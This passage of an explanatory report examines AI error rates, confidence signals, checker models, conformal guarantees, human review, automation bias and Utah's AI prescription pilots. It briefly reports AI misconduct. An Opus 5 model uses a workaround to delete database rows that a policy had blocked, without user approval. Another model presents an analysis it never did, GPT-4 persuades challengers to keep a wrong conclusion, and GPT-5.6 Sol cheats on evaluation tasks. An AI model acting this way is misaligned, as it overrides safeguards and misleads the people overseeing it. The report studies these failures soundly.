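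A probe trained by Nguyen and colleagues chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the score gap did, and it cut needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5. They trained it on the parts of each model that most affected this choice, typically about 5% of the model's components. The improvement carried over to benchmarks outside the training data and to models with 27 to 35 billion parameters. The researchers had less success making the models themselves more cautious. Even a thousandfold amplification of the components that favour abstaining hardly changed the number of unanswerable questions the models leaned towards answering.

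These results concern only unanswerable questions. Many hallucinations are wrong answers to answerable questions, and the AUROC of 0.81 doesn't show how well the same signal would detect those. A company that buys access to a closed model usually can't read the model's internal activity, so it would depend on the developer to provide the score.

Anthropic has found comparable signals in an early version of Opus 5. It used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short English descriptions, and applied it mostly to transcripts that its monitoring had flagged as concerning. When the model invented facts, the descriptions often referred to fabrication. A developer could in principle turn such a signal into a warning for the user, but a review of flagged transcripts can't show how many invented facts the tool would miss in ordinary use, or how many true statements it would flag.

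Another transcript from the same review shows why an internal signal can't catch every error. A policy had blocked Opus 5 from deleting rows from a live database. Just before it used a workaround to delete them, the descriptions suggested that it assumed the user had approved the deletion, but the user had not. A detector that looks for signs of doubt or invention would find neither if the model represents a falsehood as true.

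### A second model as checker

A system can have a second model answer the same question independently and accept an answer only when the two agree. This helps less the more often the two models make the same mistakes.

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions and each gets 100 wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about ten questions. If they give the same wrong answer on one of those ten, they will agree on about 810 right answers and one wrong one. The error rate among the answers they agree on is then about 0.1%, compared with 10% for each model alone.

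Now suppose the second model repeats half of the first model's wrong answers and makes its other 50 mistakes on questions the first model got right. The two agree on 850 right answers and 50 wrong ones, so 5.6% of the accepted answers are wrong. Each model is as accurate as before, but the check now removes only half the errors instead of nearly all.

| Two models, each wrong on 100 of 1,000 questions | Agree and right | Agree and wrong | Error rate among accepted answers |
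|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 810 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Half the errors shared | 850 | 50 | 5.6% |

Different models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) found that when two models both got a question on one leaderboard wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Some of this agreement is chance, because multiple-choice questions offer few wrong options. But the paper also found that more accurate models tended to have more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. A likely cause is that the models learn from much of the same text, so a false claim that is common on the web can produce the same error in all of them.

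A checker from the same model family can still be useful. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 compare a draft of the Opus 5 alignment assessment with the company's internal discussions. According to its review, the draft understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them, and Anthropic revised the draft. The review also noted that when Opus 5 directs other AI agents, it can pass their claims on to the user without verifying them. Using several models therefore doesn't ensure that any of them checks the answer.

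A checker's errors are more likely to be independent of the original model's if the checker uses different evidence. A model that reads the relevant contract can catch a mistake that another model made when answering from memory, and a calculator won't repeat a model's arithmetic error. But if both models read the same misleading document, their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is true.

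### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal methods turn a confidence score into a guarantee, even if the score is badly calibrated. Suppose a hospital uses a model to choose a billing code for each patient visit. The model scores every possible code, and the hospital wants a short list that contains the right one 90% of the time.

The system starts with 99 past visits whose right codes are known, and records the score the model gave the right code for each visit. It then ranks these scores from highest to lowest and takes the 90th as its cut-off. For each new visit, the system lists every code that scores at least as high as the cut-off. The probability that the list contains the right code is at least 90%.

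This follows from counting ranks. If the new visit and the 99 old ones come from the same population and their order doesn't matter, the score of the new visit's right code is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th. In 90 of those 100 ranks, the score is at or above the cut-off, so the code is on the list. With n past cases and an allowed failure rate of α, the cut-off is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), counting from the highest score and rounding the position up to a whole number.

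This argument holds however good or bad the model is. If the model is poor, the right codes often get low scores, so the cut-off is low and the lists are long. A list of 15 codes may satisfy the guarantee but save little work.

The 90% guarantee does not cover the hospital accepting a code automatically whenever the list contains only one. Out of 1,000 new visits, about 100 lists will miss the right code. If 600 of the 1,000 lists contain a single code, all 100 failures could be among them, and about 17% of the automatically accepted codes would be wrong. To limit that error rate, the hospital would have to test the single-code lists separately.

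Free text has no fixed list of possible answers, so Mohri and Hashimoto adapted the approach in 2024. Their method splits a response into claims, scores each one and removes those below a cut-off. It sets the cut-off using past responses whose claims people have checked, so that at least a chosen share of new responses, such as 90%, will contain no false claims. A response with every claim removed also counts as free of errors, so a system can meet the guarantee with responses that contain very little information.

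All these guarantees are averages over cases like the ones used to set the cut-off. Suppose that 90% of the hospital's visits are routine and 10% are complicated, and that the lists contain the right code for 95% of the routine visits but only 45% of the complicated ones. The average is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, which meets the guarantee. But a clerk who handles only complicated visits would find the right code missing more than half the time.

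If the hospital then opens a specialist clinic and half its visits become complicated, the average falls to 70%. This doesn't violate the guarantee, which applies only when new visits resemble the old ones. The hospital could set a separate cut-off for complicated visits, but it would need enough past examples of them and a reliable way to recognize them before it knows the right code.

If the model changes, as when the patients change, the old scores no longer show how it will behave. Changing only the settings may have the same effect. thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that raising that model's reasoning effort often turned "I don't know" into a wrong answer. A hospital that updates its model or changes the effort setting would therefore need to score the past visits again and set a new cut-off.

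## Do people catch the errors that remain?

Confidence scores, second models and conformal methods all miss some wrong answers. The last safeguard is usually a person, such as a doctor who reads a drafted reply before it goes to the patient. How much this helps depends on the share of errors that reviewers catch, which may fall as errors become rarer.

Suppose an older model gets 10% of its answers wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, so 2% of all answers are still wrong after review. Its replacement gets 1% wrong, but reviewers catch only 40% of those errors, so 0.6% of answers are still wrong. The model's error rate has fallen by 90%, but the rate of errors that reach users has fallen by only 70%.

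A smaller improvement in the model could leave users worse off. If the new model got 5% of answers wrong and reviewers caught 40% of the errors, 3% of answers would be uncaught errors, up from 2%. In this example, the share of errors that reviewers miss has tripled from 20% to 60%, so the model's error rate must fall by more than two thirds before users benefit.

### Automation bias

People show automation bias when they accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence, or overlook a problem because the machine didn't report it. Skitka's *Automation* describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and pressed a button whenever one of 100 events occurred, such as a gauge entering its red zone.

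Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and gave instructions. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six other occasions. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right, but they still missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without the aid missed only 0.18 (3%). They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). They estimated that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time, so overestimating its accuracy doesn't explain their errors.

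But people can rely on a system too much and still do better than they would alone. The students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for the group without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and lost about six on the 12 where it failed. At those rates, the aid would have helped overall unless it failed on about one event in five or more.

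Professionals can also fail to catch a computer's errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes flight simulations in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. Yet the same pilots said on a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

Experience helps people catch errors, but even experienced people miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, reports a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The least experienced rated 79.7% correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong.

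### Rare errors are easier to miss

For *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects. When half the displays contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30% and were quicker to decide that no tool was there. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it can be much larger for very rare targets. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

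Some of these misses are slips made in haste. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many of them disappeared when people could correct their last response. But later experiments with realistic x-ray images of luggage still found the effect even when people could do this.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies the finding to AI, arguing that highly accurate output can cost more to verify because the remaining errors are rare. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate. This is plausible, but checking a paragraph is different from searching a picture, because a reader can look straight at a wrong date and not know it is wrong, however often errors occur.

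Reviewers may also have good reason to check less. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) predicts that when workers know how reliable a model is, improving the model may not reduce the errors that get past them. A simple calculation shows why. Let q be the model's error rate and t the minutes a worker spends checking an answer. Suppose that the chance of missing an error shrinks exponentially with time, at a rate k, and that a missed error does as much harm as c minutes of lost work. The worker's total expected cost is then:

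t + c × q × e^(−kt)

This is lowest when the share of answers with an undetected error, q × e^(−kt), equals 1/(ck), which doesn't depend on q. If k is 0.5 and c is 200, the share is 1%. The worker checks each answer for 4.6 minutes and catches 90% of the errors if the model is wrong 10% of the time, but checks for 1.4 minutes and catches half if the model is wrong 2% of the time. Either way, 1% of answers are still wrong after review. A more accurate model lowers that share only if its own error rate is below 1%, at which point the worker stops checking.

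Making answers easier to check, by contrast, reduces the share of undetected errors even if the model is no better. If k doubles, perhaps because each claim links to the right paragraph of its source, that share halves. These predictions are for a worker who weighs costs perfectly. *Counting the Bandages* tests some of its other predictions on AI reviewers, not people.

### How many errors people catch in a model's answers

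Doctors missed most of the errors that researchers planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. In a 2025 experiment, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with drafted replies, as summarized in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Four drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of these, and only one physician addressed all four. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

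More than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, so rarity can't explain this result. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error in each faulty draft, but according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), they sent only 35% to 45% of those drafts without edits. In at least a fifth of cases, then, a physician edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that counts edits as evidence of careful review would overestimate how many errors its doctors catch.

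Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomized trial in which 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of such training diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Physicians given the original recommendations scored 84.9%, while those given recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. Since the other three recommendations were sound, the drop on the faulty cases was probably about twice the overall drop of 11.6 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether doctors would have done better on their own.

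In the first experiment of *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), 359 people answered seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. Some worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot that the researchers had set to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on the rest. People who consulted it followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

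People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was not. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, so their overall accuracy was around 51%, slightly better than working alone. At these rates, people would do as well with a chatbot as without one if it were right only about 36% of the time. But access to the chatbot raised their confidence by 11.7 percentage points, about twice as much as their accuracy. In a later experiment, paying people for right answers and giving them feedback after each puzzle did not eliminate their tendency to follow wrong answers.

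Review also takes time, even when it misses errors. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* describes a study of 10,679 replies to patients in which physicians given AI drafts spent longer reading, took just as long to reply and sent longer messages. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), reporting on an analysis of 146,000 patient conversations, warns that correcting drafts can use up the time they were meant to save.

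### Fluent answers and models that argue back

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people evaluating chatbot answers noticed fewer errors as the answers became more fluent and plausible. It also cites work by Steyvers and colleagues showing that the style and length of an explanation affect users' confidence regardless of its quality. So even if newer models make fewer errors, the ones that remain may be harder to spot.

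Some kinds of explanation do help. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared several explanation formats for radiologists. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses and helped radiologists judge when to rely on the model. A list of possible diagnoses, a format familiar to doctors, made them more likely to follow a wrong suggestion. One likely reason is that doctors can find a faulty step in the model's reasoning but have nothing to check in a list. An explanation can also mislead, as when Claude Opus 5 justified its answer to the cube puzzle with an analysis it had never done.

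Asking the model to defend its answer is a poor way to check it. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When they questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 first produced more statistics to support it. If they persisted, it apologized, flattered them and assured them that it had been thorough, but kept its conclusion. When challenged further, it gave a wider range of arguments for that conclusion.

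*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244. Perhaps 244 took part and 72 of them tried to validate the model's answers, which would fit both accounts. Walsh doesn't give the share of consultants who accepted a wrong answer after challenging it, so the size of the effect is unclear. GPT-4 is also an old model, and newer ones may change their answers more readily when challenged. That wouldn't make challenging them a much better test, because a model that changes its answer whenever a user objects will also change right answers. Walsh recommends checking facts outside the chat and having separate models criticize the output.

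### When people don't check at all

The experiments so far mostly measure what people catch when they are shown an answer and know they are being studied. In ordinary work, they may not check. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI agents, found that they checked less when they were short of time or the stakes seemed low. Some kept prompting the agent and approving its actions while checking only whether the program ran or the result looked plausible. Several did not realize they had stopped thinking about the content until something unexpected appeared.

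Published papers also contain invented references that a quick search would expose. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) tracked citations that match no known publication in four large collections of papers. Typing errors and faulty records produced some of these before language models existed, so the researchers counted only the increase above the earlier level as evidence of hallucination. The increase shows that invented references get past authors, as they do in court filings. It doesn't show what share authors catch, because the references they removed left no trace in the papers.

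### Better ways to review

Reviewers can catch many more errors when they have a list of what to look for. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts reviewed a model's answers to scholarly questions. Only one mentioned fabricated citation details without guidance, but eight did when given a list of error types. Ten people is a small sample, and a list may also lead reviewers to report errors that aren't there, but providing one takes little effort.

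Warnings about particular answers also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a red, amber or green light based on ratings by three other models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The trial tested the two cues together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The lights would help less with errors that all four models share.

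Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews missed as many problems the automation didn't flag as people working alone did, and were just as likely to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but didn't reduce the number of problems they missed. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance double-checked more and made fewer errors. But the researchers' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect, so careful pilots may simply feel more accountable.

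Spot checks with known errors may keep reviewers alert. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the low-prevalence effect. The only one that worked was giving people short bursts of searches in which targets were common and they got feedback, but people also raised more false alarms. An employer could similarly plant errors in some drafts and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed, which would also measure how many they catch.

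AI reviewers can add to what people find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. He didn't compare the systems with human reviewers. He also didn't count false alarms, so the results don't show how much time a journal's editors would spend on mistaken complaints.

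### When review makes results worse

Reviewers can also reject correct answers. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomized study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. The physicians evidently did not make full use of its good answers. Later studies suggest that physicians benefit more when they have had training or the model is better integrated into their work.

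Mistaken corrections matter more as models improve. In 1,000 answers from the newer model in the opening example, reviewers fix four of the ten errors. If they also wrongly change 1% of the 990 right answers, they introduce about ten new errors, and 16 answers end up wrong instead of ten. Review helps here only if reviewers wrongly change fewer than about 0.4% of the right answers. With the older model, the same 1% rate adds nine errors while review removes 80, so review is clearly worthwhile.

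The people in Shaw and Nave's first experiment fell far short of that standard. When they consulted the chatbot, they rejected 7.3% of its right answers and 20.2% of its wrong ones. At those rates, they would reject about 72 right answers and two wrong ones in every 1,000 from a chatbot with a 1% error rate. They would probably learn to reject fewer answers from such a chatbot, but they might then miss even more of its errors.

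One response is to send reviewers only the answers that a confidence score marks as doubtful. In the earlier example of selective answering, nearly a quarter of the withheld answers were wrong, so reviewers would see errors often enough to stay alert. They would also see only about a third as many right answers as if they checked everything, which would give them fewer chances to change a right answer to a wrong one.

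## How low must the error rate be before answers can go unchecked?

No single error rate is low enough for every use. Whether an answer needs checking depends on how likely it is to be wrong, how much harm a wrong answer would do, how much time or money the check would take, and how many errors checking would catch.

Let p be the probability that an answer is wrong, H the harm a wrong answer does, c the cost of a check and d the share of errors the check catches. A user who never checks loses pH per answer on average. A user who always checks pays c each time and still suffers the errors that the check misses, for a total of c + (1 − d)pH. Skipping the check is cheaper when pH is less than this total, which simplifies to:

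p < c/(dH)

Suppose a check takes $5 worth of someone's time and catches 80% of errors. If a wrong answer does $50 of harm, answers can go unchecked when the error rate is below 5/(0.8 × 50), or 12.5%. If it does $100,000 of harm, the error rate must be below 5/(0.8 × 100,000), or 1 in 16,000.

Gemini 4 Carbon was wrong on about 7% of the AA-Omniscience questions it tried to answer. That rate is low enough for the $50 case but more than 1,000 times too high for the $100,000 case. Everyday questions are easier, but even if the error rate on them were 100 times lower, it would still be about 11 times too high for the $100,000 case.

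### Why a weak check raises the threshold

If the check caught only 10% of errors instead of 80%, the threshold in the $100,000 case would rise from 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 2,000, even though the answers would be no safer. The rule only compares checking with not checking, and a check that catches fewer errors is worth $5 only if errors are more common.

A user can also choose not to use the system. The table shows the costs per answer when one answer in 2,500 is wrong, each error does $100,000 of harm, and each answer, right or wrong, saves the user $20 of work.

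| | Check catches 80% of errors | Check catches 10% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm without a check | $40 | $40 |
| Cost of the check plus remaining harm | $13 | $41 |
| Best choice | Use with a check | Don't use |

With the weak check, using answers unchecked costs a dollar less than using them after checking, but both cost more than the answer is worth. Saving money by dropping a useless review step therefore doesn't show that a company's system is fit to use.

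The formula also assumes that reviewers never change a right answer to a wrong one. If they do this to a share f of the right answers, and each mistake also does harm H, the threshold becomes (c + fH)/((d + f)H). When the stakes are high, the reviewer's accuracy can matter far more than the price of the review. If f is 1 in 1,000, the threshold in the $100,000 case rises from 1 in 16,000 to about 1 in 760, because the reviewer's mistakes cost about $100 per answer on average, while the reviewer's time costs only $5.

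### Errors over many steps

A 1% error rate is a bigger problem at each step of a long task than in a single answer. If an agent needs 100 steps and has an independent 1% chance of an error at each, it finishes without error only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To finish 99% of such tasks without error, it would need an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 per step.

This calculation is too pessimistic if errors cluster. Suppose the agent makes no mistakes on nine tasks in ten, but errs on 10% of the steps in the tenth. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, yet it finishes 90% of its tasks without error. The calculation is also too pessimistic if the agent catches its own mistakes. An agent that corrects 90% of its mistakes before they do any damage has an effective error rate of 0.1% per step, and finishes about 90% of 100-step tasks without an uncorrected error. But one mistake can also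 lead to others, as when models in the HalluHard conversations repeated their earlier bad references.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, found that GPT-5's failures cluster strongly by task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports its results on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run had an even chance of success, GPT-5 would succeed all six times on only about one task in 64.

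When an agent's failures cluster on certain kinds of task, a company that uses it for the same kinds repeatedly can learn which ones to check. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently an agent succeeds or fails on each task. Its consistency score is the average of (2s − 1)² over all tasks, where s is the share of runs of a task that succeed. An agent that always completes half its tasks and never completes the other half scores 1, while an agent with an even chance on every task scores 0, although both succeed half the time.

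The study tested 15 models on two benchmarks. Its combined score measured how consistent an agent is, how well it copes with faults and reworded instructions, and how well its confidence predicts success. Over two years of model releases, this score rose only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. The paper dates from February 2026, so it doesn't cover the current models.

METR summarizes each model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task the model is expected to complete at a given success rate. It measures length by how long the task takes a human expert. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the horizons at 50% and 80% success, taken from METR's data file.

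| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

If agents made fatal mistakes at a constant rate per hour of human work, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times the 80% horizon. All the measured ratios are larger, so these models fail on short tasks more often than a constant rate would predict from their success on long ones. Clustering would produce this pattern, because a model cannot do some short tasks at all. But the estimates are rough. For Mythos Preview, the 95% confidence interval is 8.5 to 55 hours at 50% success and 1.6 to 6.7 hours at 80%.

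OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the company's own research tasks. It estimates that in October OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. If a task twice as long were equivalent to two independent shorter tasks, the success rate would have fallen from 46% to 21%. The kind of work mattered more than the length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring model training and 25% when writing code for the systems that run models.

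An 80% success rate is too low for most unchecked work. Under the decision rule, skipping the check is worthwhile only if an unnoticed failure would do less than c/(dp) of harm. Suppose a reviewer can check a three-hour piece of work for $50 and catch 80% of the failures. With a 20% failure rate, the limit is about $310. An unnoticed failure in a rough draft might do less harm than that, but one in a change to a bank's software is unlikely to.

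METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. It says that estimating one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending METR's curve for Mythos Preview to 99% would give a horizon of between three and four minutes, but that figure isn't reliable. The curve assumes that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty barely changes between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30. The extrapolated figure falls within that range, so the real 99% horizon could be much longer or shorter.

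Measurement has become harder since then. Metavert reports that METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if runs in which the model cheated count as failures, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considered neither figure robust. Cheating should count as failure when deciding whether to use answers unchecked, because checks are meant to catch faked results. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers newer public models, and its full title adds that their capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

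### What other industries require

Engineers in other fields have long set numerical limits on failure. The best-known limit comes from aviation, where the US regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, as Rabanser and colleagues note. Regulators tolerate lesser faults much more often. Hallucination rates usually don't separate errors by severity, and AI developers could usefully adopt this practice.

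Aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours can't be applied directly to a chatbot, because a flight hour and an answer are different units. If a medical chatbot gave a million answers a day and one in a billion was catastrophic, it would give a catastrophic answer about every 1,000 days. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many people the other answers help. An aircraft also meets its target as a whole, with backup systems and a crew, so it should be compared with a model and all the safeguards around it.

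Industrial plants use safety integrity levels to grade equipment such as a valve that shuts when the pressure gets too high. For the strictest level, SIL 4, Rabanser and colleagues give a dangerous failure probability of less than 1 in 100,000. The standard that defines the levels, IEC 61508, gives a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, which applies each time the equipment has to act. A valve that has to act once in ten years and fails one time in 10,000 will fail about once in 100,000 years, while a chatbot that answers 1,000 dosing questions a day and errs at the same rate will make a mistake about every ten days.

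Engineers also reach such low figures by duplicating equipment. If two valves each fail one time in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail together one time in a million. Duplication helps less with language models, because different models often give the same wrong answer.

A third comparison is with driverless cars, which people usually judge against human drivers. On American roads, a little over one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. A company can compare its crashes per mile with those of human drivers on similar roads, without putting a price on a death. The same approach suits AI answers well, because it compares a system with whatever people would otherwise use. A patient who would otherwise see a specialist needs a better system than a patient who would otherwise see nobody.

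The difficulty is a lack of human baselines. The Stanford study of legal research tools and the broadcasters' study of news answers had none, and the physicians' scores on HealthBench Professional don't show how often their answers were dangerous. Harm from wrong answers is also harder to track than car crashes, which leave wreckage and police reports, because nobody may trace the harm back to the answer. Matching the human average is also a modest standard, since the average for drivers includes people who drive drunk.

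### The case for trusting sooner

People already act on unchecked advice from fallible experts. A patient rarely asks a second doctor to confirm a routine prescription, so it would be odd to insist on checking answers from an AI system that makes fewer mistakes than the doctor.

Experts also disagree with each other, which makes a very low error rate hard to define. The company Doctronic has a pilot in Utah in which an AI system renews existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended in the first five months. A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first didn't approve, and at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of all cases. So the second physician sided with the AI in about two thirds of the disagreements. Much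 of the 9% was evidently ordinary disagreement between doctors, although the sample was small and the data came from the physicians.

Checking also delays help. In October 2026, Nolla Health began another pilot in Utah, in which an AI system, rather than a doctor, writes prescriptions for acne treatments. Nolla says that patients in Utah wait 61 days on average for a dermatologist, that 11 counties have none, and that only about 10% of people with acne ever see one, according to 890 KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*. Nolla has a product to sell, but if its figures are roughly right, many of its patients would otherwise get no prescription.

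A more expensive or slower check also raises the threshold, because it increases c in the decision rule. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla's app costs about $5 a month and a typical visit to a dermatologist $150 to $300. But the check isn't always a full appointment. A physician may need only a few minutes to review the AI's prescription on a screen, so the price of a visit is a much stronger argument for using the AI than for using it unchecked.

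If a check takes a specialist away from a patient with cancer, c also includes the harm to that patient. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, asks in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* whether dermatologists should spend their time on basic acne or on melanoma.

Finally, many errors are reversible, which lowers H even if the model doesn't improve. The most likely side effects of acne creams are redness, dryness and peeling, and patients can stop using the creams. Nolla also has its patients check in every week, which should quickly reveal a treatment that isn't working.

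### The case against

An error often harms someone other than the person who skipped the check. When Stephen Aarons filed an appeal brief without checking it, he paid a $5,000 fine, but his client has to wait in prison while a new lawyer starts over. If a user bears only a tenth of a $100,000 harm and counts only that share, they will set the threshold error rate at 1 in 1,600, ten times as high as it should be.

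A model can also repeat the same error to many users. Suppose 1,000 patients each ask a different doctor the same question, and each doctor has an independent 1% chance of getting it wrong. About ten patients will get a wrong answer, and there is practically no chance that 100 will. If they all ask one model, which has a 1% chance of being wrong about that question and gives everyone the same answer, the expected number of wrong answers is still ten, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 patients get the wrong answer.

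The decision rule gives the same result for these two situations because it uses only the average. They differ when the total harm grows faster than the number of errors, as it would if 1,000 people with the same drug reaction arrived at a few hospitals in one week. But the developer can correct a shared error for everyone at once, if somebody notices it.

Liability is a further problem. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford called Doctronic's contract with Utah murky in a commentary because of how it handles the company's accountability if prescribing errors injure patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* has since given a fuller answer. Every prescription is issued under the licence of a physician who oversees the system. Patients can still sue for malpractice, companies may not broadly disclaim liability, and they must self-insure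 or carry insurance that covers harm from the AI.

These rules make the company that decides how much to check bear more of the harm from errors, which should bring its threshold closer to the right one. They also hold a physician responsible for prescriptions that, in the later stages of a pilot program, nobody reads before they are sent.

Some doctors oppose using AI's medical answers unchecked for now. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told the Los Angeles Times that AI tools which practise medicine alone would have to be held to very high standards, "just as humans are", and that he doubted they could meet them, HealthDay reports. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state about the Doctronic pilot, protesting that the state hadn't consulted it and warning of a risk to residents. The state kept the pilot but removed two drugs from the pilot's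 list.

### Outputs that a machine can check

If a check takes almost no time or money and catches almost every error, the error rate below which answers can go unchecked is close to zero. Checking every answer is then worthwhile, almost regardless of how often the model is wrong.

The best example is a formal proof written for a proof checker such as Lean. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. Reading the original at one line per second, without a break, would take about 200 days, but the program's check makes that unnecessary. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, which takes much less time.

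Few outputs allow a check this complete. A program can confirm that a schedule has no clashes or that a bill adds up. Tests can show that code works in the cases they cover. A program can also confirm that a cited paper exists, but most of the research claims that GPT-5.2 with web search got wrong on HalluHard would have passed that check. An easy check of one property is worth having, but the threshold for unchecked use still applies to every error it can't detect.

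Fixed rules can limit the harm from a wrong answer even when they can't confirm that an answer is right. Nolla's system can choose from only eight acne medicines, all applied to the skin. It must block or refer patients who are under 18 or pregnant, or who have severe acne. No program can check whether the chosen medicine is the best one, but these rules keep H low by preventing the system from prescribing isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause serious birth defects.

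### Utah's staged withdrawal of review

A second way to avoid fixing one threshold in advance is to start by checking everything and check less as evidence accumulates. The Nolla pilot does this in three stages. At first, a physician must approve every prescription before it reaches a pharmacy. After the system has treated 100 patients, it issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews them afterwards, once a week. After another 400 patients, the review shrinks to a monthly sample of at least 10% of prescriptions, according to HealthDay.

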